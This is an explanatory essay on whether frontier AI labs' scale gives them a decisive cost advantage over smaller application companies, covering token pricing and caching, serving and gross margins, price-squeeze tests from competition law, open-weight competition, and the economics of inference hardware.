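# Do frontier AI labs' scale give them a decisive cost advantage over smaller AI application companies?

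## Labs, application companies and what a decisive cost advantage is

A frontier lab trains artificial intelligence models at or near the best available capability and sells access to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. An application company sells a product that runs mainly on models that other companies trained. Harvey, for example, makes an assistant for lawyers, and others make tools for programmers, doctors or call centres.

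The labs supply these companies and also compete with them. OpenAI sells ChatGPT, and Anthropic sells Claude, to the same law offices and software teams that application companies want as customers. Because a lab runs its models on a much larger scale than any application company, it may be able to sell finished products at prices that smaller companies cannot sustain. This depends on who pays for what and on which of several meanings of "scale" applies.

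### Who does what

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic policy body, describes a supply chain that starts with chip designers such as Nvidia and the manufacturers who make their chips. Other firms build the chips into server racks, data-centre operators install and power the racks, and cloud providers sell access to the computing power.

Labs own or rent such computers to train models and to serve them. Serving, also called inference, means running a finished model to answer requests. Training has two stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines pre-training as the initial and most compute-intensive stage, in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of data. Post-training then shapes the model for particular tasks and behaviour.

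Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the hardware can run and adapt these open-weight models, subject to their licences. Inference hosts, such as the American company Fireworks, charge a fee to run open-weight models or customers' own models. An application company can buy access to a model from a lab, from a cloud that resells a lab's model, or from a host.

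An application company can also benefit from having a lab's model adapted. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the company cleans and uploads its own specialised data and the lab does the extra training (fine-tuning, a form of post-training) on its own machines. The lab charges one fee for the fine-tuning and another each time the company uses the adapted model. The adapted model stays on the lab's servers because the lab does not hand over its weights, whereas a company that adapts an open-weight model can move it to another host.

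One firm can occupy several of these places at once. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and sells finished products built on them. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) says such a firm can favour its own products, bundle AI with things customers already buy, and make switching more expensive.

### One request, from the click to the bill

Harvey explains its system with the example of a lawyer asking whether the "pass-through" defence can stop a federal court in northern California from certifying a class action. A planning model breaks the question into sub-questions and a list of case-law searches. The software sends each piece to a suitable model, and the planning model merges the results into one answer. A single question can take dozens or even hundreds of model calls.

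Harvey's software calls a model by sending text through an API, the interface through which a lab sells use of its models to other companies' software. Some calls go to the lab and others to a cloud provider that hosts the same model, for instance because a client wants its documents processed in Europe. The model reads the text and writes its reply in tokens, units of a few characters each.

The law firm pays Harvey for the product, and Harvey pays for the tokens. Harvey pays the lab if it calls the lab directly. If it uses a service that a cloud company operates, such as Amazon's Bedrock, the cloud company bills it, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Whichever company runs the model also pays for chips, buildings and electricity. Harvey warns customers that it may throttle excessive use, which is a sensible precaution because its own bill grows with every question.

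Programming tools work in much the same way but make more requests. In 2025 the code editor Cursor collected a programmer's recent files and conversation on its own servers in Amazon's cloud, then forwarded them to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Fireworks. It made requests on every keystroke to suggest the next piece of code, according to Cursor's *Security* page. Willison (2025), in *Cursor*, remarked that such lists of suppliers are a good way for outsiders to learn how a product works.

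Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX, which trains the Grok models, had acquired it, so Cursor is no longer an independent application company. Zed, another editor, still follows the ordinary pattern: when a programmer chooses a model hosted by Zed, Zed passes the prompt to one of its AI providers, according to its *Subprocessor List*. A programmer can instead connect an outside agent through their own account with a provider and deal with that provider directly.

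### Prices, costs and margins

Labs publish list prices per million tokens, which are usually higher for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written for Claude Opus 5.5, one of its larger models. An hour of coding in which the model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000 costs 20 cents for reading and 30 cents for writing, plus a small charge for machine time.

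Few heavy users pay exactly that. If 40,000 of the 50,000 tokens repeat text from earlier requests, the buyer can use prompt caching, which stores the processed form of that text so that it is cheaper to read again. Anthropic charges a twentieth of the normal rate for reading stored text on this model, so the bill falls from 50 cents to just under 35. The average price across all 65,000 tokens falls from $7.69 per million to about $5.35. The effective price is this average after caching, half-price batch processing for work that can wait, and any negotiated discount. Two companies buying the same model at the same list price can pay quite different effective prices, depending on how repetitive their work is.

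Serving margin is the share of token revenue left after the cost of serving paying customers. If a lab spends 20 cents to serve a request that brings in 50 cents, its serving margin is 60%. This margin excludes the costs of training and of serving free users. Gross margin is the share of all revenue left after whatever a company books as cost of revenue, which varies between companies. One company may include the computing its free users consume, while another books it as marketing. That choice alone may explain why one company reports a gross margin of 40% and another 60%.

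### Four things that pass for a scale advantage

The simplest cost advantage is cheaper production. A large lab can spread many customers' requests over the same machines and keep those machines busy, so each token costs less to make. Application companies mostly buy their tokens, so they share the saving if competition among labs lowers API prices. They lose only if the lab keeps the saving for its own products.

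That also lets labs use tokens at cost, which is a separate advantage. A lab answering a question in its own chat product pays only the cost of serving the model, while Harvey pays a price that includes the lab's margin to answer the same question with the same model. The advantage depends on that margin and would disappear if competition between labs pushed prices down to cost. It is also smaller than it looks when computers are scarce, because a lab that uses tokens itself gives up the chance to sell them.

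Labs also pay for training, which, unlike serving, costs the same whether one customer or a hundred million use the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on computing for serving, against revenue of $4.5 billion. Training therefore took about 91 cents of each dollar of revenue. With twice the revenue and the same training bill, it would have taken 46 cents. These figures are only a rough illustration, because the revenue and training numbers come from press reports of the company's own projections, and Epoch AI worked out the serving cost from a reported gross margin of 40%.

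Spreading the cost of training over many customers gives a lab an advantage mainly over smaller labs. An application company that buys tokens does not have to train a frontier model; it pays a share of its supplier's training costs through the price. The lab's advantage affects application companies indirectly, by making it expensive for them to replace their suppliers with a comparable model of their own. Labs also have to pay to train each new generation of models, so they always have new training costs to spread.

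People also use "scale advantage" to mean the ability to fund losses for longer, which doesn't make anything cheaper to produce. The same press reports put Anthropic's projected 2025 loss at $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, and investors' money covers a loss of that kind. Selling below cost can affect a smaller competitor in the same way as having lower costs, because customers see only the low price. But a lab with lower costs can keep its price low indefinitely, while a lab that sells below cost eventually has to raise its price, cut its costs or find more money.

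Telling the two apart requires deciding which costs a price should cover. Competition authorities have had to settle this in predatory pricing cases, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) use two measures. Average avoidable cost is what a company would have saved by not producing the extra output, which for a lab is mostly the cost of serving its models. Long-run average incremental cost adds the product's fixed costs over its whole life, including the cost of capital. The price of a chat subscription might easily cover the avoidable cost without covering these fixed costs as well.

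Even the second definition is open to argument, because a lab trains a model once and sells it both through its API and in its own products. If the lab would have trained the model for the API business alone, almost none of the pre-training cost belongs to the chat product under this definition. The chat product then looks cheap to run, and API customers appear to be paying for the research.

### When the advantage is decisive

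A lab's cost advantage is decisive when an application company that is equally good at everything else cannot match the lab's price without losing money, and this lasts long enough to matter.

The wording is adapted from competition law. In a price squeeze (the European Commission says "margin squeeze"), a supplier that competes with its own customers sets its input price so close to its retail price that those customers cannot cover their costs. To detect one, the Commission normally asks whether the supplier's own retail business would make a profit if it had to pay the same price for the input as its rivals. The test uses the supplier's own retail costs, so the result doesn't depend on whether a badly run rival loses money or an unusually good one survives.

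The legal test and the economic question differ in two ways. The Commission's rule applies only to a supplier that is dominant in the market for the input, but a lab could have a decisive cost advantage without being dominant. The rule also applies whether or not the supplier ever recovers the money it loses on a squeeze, while the economic question depends on whether the lab makes money. A lab has a decisive cost advantage if it can squeeze its customers and still earn a return on its own product, but if it loses money doing so, it is relying on its ability to absorb losses.

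The Commission refers to operating profitably "on a lasting basis" but does not specify a number of months. In AI the period cannot be very short, because prices and products change quickly. The OECD found that a model typically stays among the best for its price for only a few months. A squeeze that ends with the next model release therefore matters little. It is more likely to be decisive if it persists through several releases, after the application company has had time to change suppliers and reduce its token use.

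Even then, a real cost gap may not be decisive. In an example with invented numbers, a lab spends 60 cents to make the tokens it sells to an application company for a dollar. Both sell a similar product at $100 a month, and their other costs, including the cost of capital, are the same. The table compares a product in which tokens are 10% of the price with one in which they are 80%.

| Per user, per month | Tokens are 10% of the price | Tokens are 80% of the price |
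|---|---|---|
| Application company's token bill | $10 | $80 |
| Its other costs | $80 | $10 |
| Its profit at a price of $100 | $10 | $10 |
| Lab's cost for the same tokens | $6 | $48 |
| Lab's other costs | $80 | $10 |
| Lab's surplus at $100, before training | $14 | $42 |
| Lab's surplus at $90, before training | $4 | $32 |

The cost gap, as a share of the product's price, is the token share multiplied by the lab's saving on each token. With a 40% saving, the gap is 4% for the product with a 10% token share and 32% for the product with an 80% token share.

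At $90 the application company just breaks even in both cases. To push it into a loss where tokens are 10% of the price, the lab has to charge even less, and it has only $4 per user left to cover both the price cut and training. The application company can make up those $4 by cutting its other costs by 5%, or by offering something customers will pay a little more for.

Where tokens are 80% of the price, the lab could charge $60 and still have $2 left. The application company would lose $30 on every user, and would still lose money if it cut all its other costs to zero. It would have to reduce its token bill by using fewer tokens, a smaller model or a cheaper supplier. Harvey has some room to do this because it buys from three labs. Grupen (2026), in *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design*, says Harvey uses several models because they have different strengths and because not depending on one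 provider makes it more resilient.

A product's token share can also change. AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, use far more tokens per task than a chat does, so a customer's token bill can rise even as the price per token falls. An application company can start near the left-hand column and move to the right as its product takes on more work.

The case for a decisive advantage would be stronger if capable application companies spent most of their revenue on tokens and lost money whenever they matched a lab's price, while the lab covered its full costs at that price. The losses would have to continue after the companies had tried other labs, open-weight models and models they had post-trained themselves. The case would be weaker if application companies earned steady gross margins while matching the labs' prices, if tokens were a small part of their costs, or if the labs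 lost money on their own cheap products. A single bankruptcy is weak evidence, as is rapid growth paid for by investors.

Cursor's sale to SpaceX can be read in more than one way. Cursor said in its announcement that SpaceX's computing power would let it build stronger models that are "more economical to run". If so, the sale gave Cursor lower production costs. But it also gave Cursor an owner with far more money, and a company explaining its own sale has good reason to emphasize savings for customers.

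## The argument that scale decides

People who expect the labs to win usually point to more than cheap tokens. They argue that a lab's size also gives it the best model, the money to build the next one and control over who may use it, and that an application company cannot compete with all of these advantages at once.

### Where the profit has gone

The financial part of the case comes from *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), by the chip and data-centre research firm SemiAnalysis. It argues that infrastructure suppliers, first Nvidia and then power companies and memory-chip makers, took the profit from AI between 2023 and 2025, while the labs earned very little on their tokens. By its account, this changed in December 2025, when AI agents became good enough for ordinary office work. Customers began to buy far more tokens and choose more expensive models, while new chips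 and better software cut the cost of producing each token. Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to more than $44 billion in about four months, and its estimated margin also rose.

Their claim that the labs are now "capturing all the value" overstates even their own evidence, since they also report wider margins at inference hosts and a sixfold rise in memory prices within a year.

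In August 2026, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that the application layer had so far "generated very little value" and that users keep most of what the models are worth. On this account, the labs do increasingly well, while the application companies between them and their customers get little.

### The labs' share of start-up revenue

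*Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, by Efrati and Palazzolo for the news site The Information in May 2026, puts the combined annualized revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups at nearly $80 billion, 112% more than six months before. The 34 include sellers of both models and applications. Anthropic and OpenAI's 89% share was 4.5 percentage points higher than half a year earlier, Hwang reported for the Korean outlet DigitalToday.

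By those numbers, the other 32 companies together took in about $9 billion a year, up from about $6 billion six months before. They grew by roughly half and still lost share, because the two labs more than doubled.

The 89% is a share of sales, not profit. It also counts some money twice, because a customer's payment to an application company counts as that company's revenue, and whatever the company then pays Anthropic for tokens counts again as Anthropic's. So the figure cannot show how customers divide their spending between the labs' own products and everyone else's. Both labs also give part of their revenue to cloud partners. The list leaves out publicly traded companies such as Microsoft, which had at least $6 billion of revenue from its Copilot products, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*.

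Later counts support this. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two labs' combined annualized revenue at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) puts their share of corporate AI spending at 86%, up from 67% a year earlier. But revenue figures for private companies can change substantially. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) puts OpenAI's at $50 billion in October. The earlier, higher figure had counted sales through partners in full.

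### The fear of absorption

Founders and investors worry less about margins than about a lab building their product into its own. Doria (2025), in *The Model is the Product*, predicted that the labs "will go up the application layer" and try to take most of the value there. Elad Gil, a venture capitalist, said in October 2025 that the main threat to application start-ups was this kind of forward integration, in which a supplier moves into its customers' business. He cited Microsoft, which used Windows to make Office dominant, as a precedent, according to TBPN Digest's *Elad Gil on AI market crystallization* (2025). Six months later he urged founders of successful AI companies to "take a cold, hard look at exiting in the next 12-18 months" (News Controller, *The AI boom won't last, a top VC warns*, 2026). His reason was broader than competition from the labs, since he was comparing the AI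 boom with the internet boom of the 1990s.

Wordware's first product reached $1 million of annualized revenue in two weeks. Even so, in an interview for Sacra's *Owning the User-Facing Workflow*, its chief executive, Filip Kozera, concluded from the company's experience that models improve so fast that "it's not wise to power the layer just below them".

Press accounts of the 89% story disagree on whether the venture firm Sequoia Capital expects labs or applications to take most of the value. But Sequoia's Julien Bek is clear about applications sold as tools, writing in *Services* that "if you sell the tool, you're in a race against the model." He recommends selling finished work instead, such as closing a company's books. In *Avoiding Death on the Yellow Brick Road*, even a16z, a venture firm that backs application companies, advises founders to keep off the labs' main path.

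These arguments combine into one argument with six steps. Only two of the steps are purely about cost, so the argument can succeed or fail on steps unrelated to the price of a token.

### Step 1 (capability): the best model commands a premium

Customers with valuable work will pay much more for a somewhat better model. Nishball and colleagues point to Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model that cost $0.95 per million tokens read and $4 per million written when Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.7. They think Kimi puts "very little downward pressure" on the price of Opus. They add that computing power is too scarce for any one lab to serve the whole market, so the leading labs have little reason to undercut each other.

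Nicolas accepts that rivals catch up within months but argues that the labs have released newer models by then. The best open-weight models trail by about four months, while OpenAI and Anthropic typically release a new model every eight weeks. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, closed models cost 4.3 times as much per token as open ones in January 2026 and 6.2 times as much in October. But the difference shrank from 93 to 44 cents per million tokens because all prices fell.

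This step depends on how many people will pay to be at the frontier, a question Evans raises in *Ways to think about token pricing*. If application companies move most of their work to cheaper models and keep their customers, the premium exists but applies to only a small part of the market.

### Step 2 (cost): the lab uses its own model at cost

An application company pays the premium on every token its product uses, while labs "don't pay anyone else's margin", as Invisible Technologies, an AI services company, puts it.

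People who make this argument expect high prices because computing is scarce. But that scarcity also makes the lab's own use of tokens expensive, since the lab could sell them instead. The step in the argument would fail if competition brought API prices close to cost, or if labs turned out to charge their own customers enough to earn as much per token as they earn from the API.

Gavin Baker, a technology investor, makes the purest cost argument, but it mostly concerns competition among the labs. In late 2025 he argued that Google, as the cheapest producer of tokens, could "suck the economic oxygen out of the AI ecosystem", according to Aktagon's *Gavin Baker on the Evolving AI Landscape* (2025). In 2026 he emphasized Anthropic's "dramatically lower cost per token than OpenAI", according to The Transcript Desk's *Gavin Baker on Orbital Compute, TSMC, and Frontier Models*. Such a cost advantage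 hurts rival labs first, and application companies benefit if the cheapest lab sells its tokens cheaply to everyone.

### Step 3 (cost): agents use so many tokens that the token bill dominates

SemiAnalysis reports that its own spending on Claude has run as high as $10.95 million a year, and that its token bill is about 30% of what it pays its staff. Its average employee uses just under 5 billion tokens a month, and a few use far more. Agents keep rereading the same material, so more than 90% of what they read comes from the cache. Nishball and colleagues estimate the effective price of Opus 4.7 for such work at $0.99 per million tokens. At that price, 5 billion tokens a month cost about $5,000.

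If an application company sold agents to users like these for a flat fee, it would be in the same position as in the earlier example, where tokens were 80% of the price, and a lab could comfortably undercut it. But SemiAnalysis is a customer, and its 30% is a share of its payroll, not of an application company's revenue. The argument holds only if tokens take a large share of application companies' revenue even after they have sent the easy work to cheaper models. It would fail if token bills shrank as a share of revenue at companies that sell agents while their customers used the agents more.

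### Step 4 (data): use of the product improves the next model

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host (no relation to Dylan Patel), argues that training has huge economies of scale because a lab can spread the effort of teaching a model one skill over billions of sessions. He adds that a widely used model would pull further ahead if models learned from deployment, though he does not claim that they do now. A simpler version of the argument does not involve training. Mimosa Memo's *Watching the Wrong Race* argues that once a wrapper, a thin product around someone else's model, proves that people want something, "the model lab ships it as a native feature".

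The argument requires the lab's data to be more useful than the application company's. Bek expects the opposite in some trades, because a company that handles claims or tax work from start to finish collects records of good judgement that a general chat product never captures. If application companies trained specialised models on such records, and those models kept beating each new general model in their field, that would be strong evidence against the claim that the lab's data is more useful.

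### Step 5 (capability and cost): revenue pays for more computing

Dylan Patel describes a lab that spends $10 on computing to serve customers, takes in $50 and puts the profit into training. The investor Tomasz Tunguz argues that each round of profit makes the next model cheaper to build and run. A lab that earns more from each chip can also outbid others for chips. Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about 30% of the computing power added in 2026 and will take 40% to 50% in 2027. They started with a smaller share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded developers together probably had under half.

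*AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*, published by The Decoder, reports that the two labs' revenue did not cover their costs in May 2026, when they were burning more than $30 billion a year, mostly on training. The more important assumption is that extra computing power will keep producing a lead that customers notice. Patel himself says that the leading Chinese labs, except ByteDance, have 100 to 200 megawatts each, while Anthropic will have more than 5,000 by the end of 2026, and that for now the difference "doesn't matter that much". If labs with so little computing power stay close behind, the assumption is doubtful.

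The argument that scale decides is also weaker if suppliers take the profit margin. Patel reports that SpaceX has charged labs $25 million to $40 million per megawatt for computing that usually costs $10 million to $15 million.

### Step 6 (control of access): the lab keeps its newest model or feature for itself

A lab can limit application companies' access to its models without being cheaper at anything. Patel expects that, if progress speeds up, a lab could keep its best model about six months ahead of anything it sells, partly because of safety and regulation and partly for "the competitive advantage". Doria quotes Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks, who predicted that every closed provider would stop selling API access within two or three years. The labs still sell it, though Rao's deadline has not passed. Milder restrictions already exist, and Nishball and colleagues mention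 that Anthropic blocks outside agent programs like OpenClaw. Jensen, in *No, Anthropic isn't going to replace all other tech companies*, rejects the argument but fairly describes its full form, in which one company supplies the model, the format for adding skills to it, the marketplace and the software that coordinates the work, leaving little for an application to do.

All this assumes that the lab gains more from withholding a model than it loses in sales. conikeec's *Ablative Software* reports that Cursor and GitHub Copilot together supplied almost half of Anthropic's API revenue in mid-2025, while Anthropic was selling a competing coding product, and concludes that a lab's "best customers are its next casualties". But losing that revenue would hurt the lab, and a customer it turns away can go to another lab. Control of access gives labs much less of an advantage than this step assumes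 if they keep releasing new models to API customers on the day they put them in their own products, or if the companies they refuse can switch to a rival's model without losing users.

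## The argument that scale does not decide

People who expect application companies to last give three reasons, and a person can accept one while rejecting another. Some accept that the labs produce tokens more cheaply, but expect competition to make the labs pass the savings on to every buyer. Others think tokens are a small part of what customers pay for, so cheaper tokens give the labs little advantage. Others point to costs that only the labs bear, such as training a new model every few months.

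### Competition passes the saving on

*Three theses on AI value capture*, by the economists Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo, places the labs between powerful suppliers, such as Nvidia, and customers who can leave at any time. Companies aren't tied to a language model the way people are tied to Facebook by having friends there, since switching suppliers mostly means changing settings.

Martin Alderson, in *GLM 5.2 and the coming AI margin collapse (part 1)*, tried this with an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Inference hosts accept requests in the labs' own formats, so he only had to give Anthropic's coding program a new address and key. The model was slower than Anthropic's Opus, could not read images and searched the web badly, but otherwise he could hardly tell the two apart. (The host Fireworks had given him free credit for the test.)

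GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, cost about $4.40 per million output tokens, while Opus cost $25. GLM also needs more tokens for the same job. If it needed twice as many, a job that took Opus a million tokens would cost $8.80 on GLM, and Anthropic could keep its price only with buyers who thought Opus's better answer was worth the extra $16.20. An open-weight model can therefore limit the price of a model it never replaces. The analyst Nick Patience (2026) wrote in *Edition 15* of an industry newsletter that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price".

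On the same figures, prices would have to fall a long way to remove the lab's cost advantage. By Alderson's rough estimate, a lab keeps about 90% of the $25 after paying for computing, so its own product can use tokens that cost it $2.50, while an application company pays $25 for the same tokens. Switching to GLM 5.2 would cut the application company's bill to $8.80, still more than three times the lab's cost. In *Winners and losers in the coming AI margin collapse (part 2)*, Alderson forecasts that the margin on running models will head towards zero. Until it does, the margin will attract rivals, but it will also give the lab a cost advantage over the application companies that buy from it.

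Much of the software needed to run cheap models efficiently is free, so smaller companies can benefit from them too. One program, vLLM, gets two to four times as much work out of a chip by dividing its memory into small equal blocks instead of reserving a large block for each conversation. Another, SGLang, avoids reprocessing text that several requests share. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) estimates that the best hosts' private software is about 10% ahead of these free programs for unmodified models, and further ahead for customised ones. That figure does not show how far ahead the labs' own systems are. Activant is an investment firm and discloses that it may have invested in companies it discusses.

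Activant's research also contains the best evidence against the argument. It found that people on OpenRouter chose models for their intelligence, though they sometimes passed over models that were both cheaper and smarter, and that revenue was concentrating in closed models. Coding customers seem just as loyal. Bratton's *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* reports that Anthropic's coding product is holding its lead even though customers complain about its price.

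Activant replies that OpenRouter handles only 5% to 10% of the world's tokens and does not host customers' own fine-tuned models, which account for 95% of the tokens Fireworks processes. Activant also expects buyers to become more careful. Uber, for example, used up its annual budget for AI coding by April and then capped each engineer at $1,500 a month per tool. Patience's version of the argument does not depend on a shift in market share, so it can be tested only against the labs' prices.

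A harder objection is that developers may stop releasing cheap open-weight models. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) argues that no company recoups the cost of its open-weight releases. The releases depend on temporary conditions, including excess investment, the prestige of releasing models openly, and the lead that OpenAI and Anthropic have over everyone else. A developer that overtook them would probably keep its weights private. Alderson shares the worry in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, noting that licences are getting stricter. He compares open-weight models to generic drugs, which force the makers of branded drugs to cut prices.

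In October 2026 Meta announced a closed model at the frontier and, three days later, published the weights of a different one. That fits the prediction that developers keep their best models to themselves, but an open model somewhat behind the frontier may be enough to restrain prices. Garicano and Saa-Requejo want a coalition of governments to pay for a shared open model one or two steps behind the best, so that access to one doesn't depend on companies' goodwill.

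### Customers pay for more than tokens

Sierra makes AI agents that handle customer service for companies such as the insurer Cigna. It charges an agreed rate for each case that an agent resolves and nothing when the agent has to hand the case to a person. Bret Taylor, who runs Sierra and also chairs OpenAI's board, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that clients have no reason to care how many tokens a case takes. He argued that most companies want to buy a solution to a problem rather than a model.

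In *The Untrainable*, the investor Sarah Guo expects much of this business to stay with application companies even as models improve. A model does not hold a professional licence or own a law firm's files, and a client cannot sue it when its answer is wrong. A large law firm may handle close to a thousand mergers a year, and confidentiality rules stop it from letting hundreds of associates feed client documents to a general agent. The firm has to trust a supplier before that supplier can learn what good work looks like there. Guo has an interest in this market as an investor in the inference host Baseten.

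Gabe Pereyra, a co-founder of Harvey, says in Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer* that the labs' products make individual lawyers faster, while Harvey is building software to run the whole firm. (Sequoia is an investor in Harvey.) A client project can involve 20 to 30 people for six months, and a large firm has a thousand projects under way. Garicano and Saa-Requejo make a similar point about a tax authority that wants to detect fraud. Existing models can already find suspicious files, but the authority must justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, which is what slows it down.

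If these accounts are right, most application companies are like the one in the earlier example, where tokens were 10% of the price and the lab had little room to undercut.

Harvey's finances are the best objection to this argument. Its chief executive, Winston Weinberg, said in Sourcery's *$11B Harvey Hits $300M ARR & 13 Trillion Tokens* that the company used one trillion tokens in January 2026 and expected to use 12 or 13 trillion in June. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, citing an anonymous source quoted by Bloomberg, that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% to minus 50% over the same months. At minus 50%, a company spends $1.50 to deliver each dollar of revenue. Harvey had the integration, the lawyers and the customers' trust, but its costs still exceeded its revenue once agents began doing more of the work. Pricing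 by outcome could make this worse, because a seller that charges a fixed rate per case has to cover the cost of any increase in tokens per case.

Harvey responded by training its own model on top of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Constantin reports that Harvey's gross margin turned positive after the model launched in August and the company made other changes to how it uses AI. Guo expects such recoveries in general because a company that serves one trade can tune a single workflow until it needs a fraction of the tokens, while a general agent must handle any kind of task. Anthropic pointed out in a slide for investors that Harvey still needs Opus for its hardest tasks.

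Guo also considers the fear that a lab might take over a customer's market by selling its own product below cost or cutting the customer off. She thinks this could work only if one lab had no serious rivals, and that the labs want market share more than they want to put any one application company out of business. The known cut-offs do not show how a lab would treat an independent customer, because both customers had ties to a rival lab. Anthropic withdrew the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude while OpenAI was negotiating to buy Windsurf, and OpenAI moved to end its contract with Cursor after SpaceX had bought Cursor.

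None of these people claims that every application company is safe. Guo concedes that the labs are absorbing thin wrappers. In *Scott Stevenson, CEO of Spellbook, on building Cursor for contracts*, Stevenson told Asplund that Anthropic's legal tools had brought his contract-review company more customers, but that products resembling a chat box were vulnerable. When an interviewer asked Taylor whether Sierra was a bet against further progress in AI, he said he didn't know.

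### Labs carry costs that application companies avoid

Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the labs are in the same trap as EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. By 1980 EMI needed rescuing because it had spent everything it earned from the scanner on staying ahead of its imitators. They cite Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, a lab that spends $100 million on a model today would need about $580 million for its successor two years later. If a lab stops spending, its models will soon be no better than its rivals'.

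Labs also serve many people who pay little or nothing. Alderson estimates that ChatGPT has a billion or more monthly users and notes that OpenAI earns little from them beyond subscriptions. Even subscribers can lose a lab money, according to the newsletter A Letter a Day, because a flat monthly fee attracts the heaviest users. Labs commit to computing power years before they know how much customers will want, while an application company that buys tokens as it needs them pays less in a slow month.

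An application company helps pay for model training through the price of the tokens it buys, but it avoids the risk that customers won't cover that spending.

One could reply that a lab can afford its training bill if it grows fast enough. Patience reports that Anthropic told prospective investors its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the second, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. A company chooses which costs to leave out of adjusted figures. The Wall Street Journal reported a net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of the year, which Patience attributes mostly to how Anthropic accounts for its financing agreements.

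People who stress the labs' burdens can accept that Anthropic is profitable now. *unit economics vs the singularity* grants that Anthropic is about to prove a lab can make money, but warns that if progress slows, customers can switch easily and rivals can train cheaper models on a leading model's answers. The labs would then have to compete on price. However, a slowdown would also let them spend less on training, so their profits would depend on whether prices fell faster than training costs. And while investors cover a lab's losses, it can undercut application companies no matter how much it spends on training.

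### Where these arguments conflict

If tokens are a small part of an application company's costs, cheap open-weight models cannot help it much. So the claim that Kimi rescued Harvey implies that Harvey's token bill was large, even if its customers were also paying for other things.

Both arguments can be true of the same company at different times. Dawn Capital's *The AI cost conversation just changed* describes a common sequence in which a start-up launches on a lab's best model and, once it knows what its customers need, moves the work to open-weight models to protect its margin. Tokens become a small cost because the company was able to switch. A company that follows this path still depends on developers continuing to release strong open-weight models.

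Price competition also makes it harder for labs to pay for their next models from API earnings. Finished products are an obvious other source of money, so the further competition lowers token prices, the more reason a lab has to enter its customers' markets.

Application companies also may not keep the saving from cheaper tokens. When a price cut reaches all of them, competition may force them to pass it on to customers. Alderson expects users and hardware suppliers to gain most, though he thinks coding tools will benefit too. Activant expects whatever profit the labs do not take to go to the companies that run the models, while Garicano and Saa-Requejo favour the firms that put AI to work inside organisations.

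### The questions in dispute

The case for the labs and the case against them come down to different answers to these questions:

- Does the cost of producing a token keep falling as a lab grows? If a medium-sized host can get most of the same efficiency from rented chips and public software, the labs' extra size buys them little.
- How wide is the margin between what a token costs a lab and what the lab charges? Alderson's 90% would give the labs' own products an enormous head start. He also cites leaked accounts that suggest OpenAI keeps about 60% of its revenue after a broader set of costs.
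- Do labs undercut their own customers? Alderson says coding tools paid close to retail prices for tokens and lost money on their heaviest users. That would be a price squeeze only if the labs' own subscriptions were too cheap for an equally efficient rival to match.
- Can a small company train a model that is good enough for its own field? The customer-service company Fin says it can. In Fin's *The age of vertical models is here*, it reports that one large customer's share of resolved cases rose from 68% to 75% when Fin replaced a lab's model with its own. Pereyra is more guarded, because Harvey cannot train on its clients' confidential files and its artificial ones do not yet match what lawyers actually ask for.
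- Do rival labs and open-weight models hold prices down, even for the best model on the market? Prices for older levels of ability could collapse without helping a company whose customers insist on the newest model.
- What happened in earlier industries? Dubach, in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, compares cheap open models to the small steel mills that undercut the large ones. Taylor points out that Amazon and Microsoft, for all their scale in cloud computing, did not take over every kind of business software. Nicolas draws the opposite lesson from email and the web, where anyone could use the underlying technology and a few companies still came to dominate.

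## How scale lowers the cost of producing tokens

A large lab saves money mostly by keeping its chips busy, because a chip costs its owner about the same each hour whether it serves one user or a hundred. The savings per token depend on how a model uses the chip and how much traffic it takes to keep the chip busy.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It also stores intermediate results for every token, known as the key-value cache, to avoid recomputing them. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's weights and the stored results from memory, but does little arithmetic with them. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) explains that the speed of decode therefore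 depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory.

SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives the example of a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, which has to read about 21 gigabytes of weights to write one token with the open-weight model GLM-5. The server can read 64 terabytes a second, so it could write at most about 3,000 tokens a second for a single user, who would have to pay for the whole machine. In practice it writes far fewer, because starting and synchronising each step takes time.

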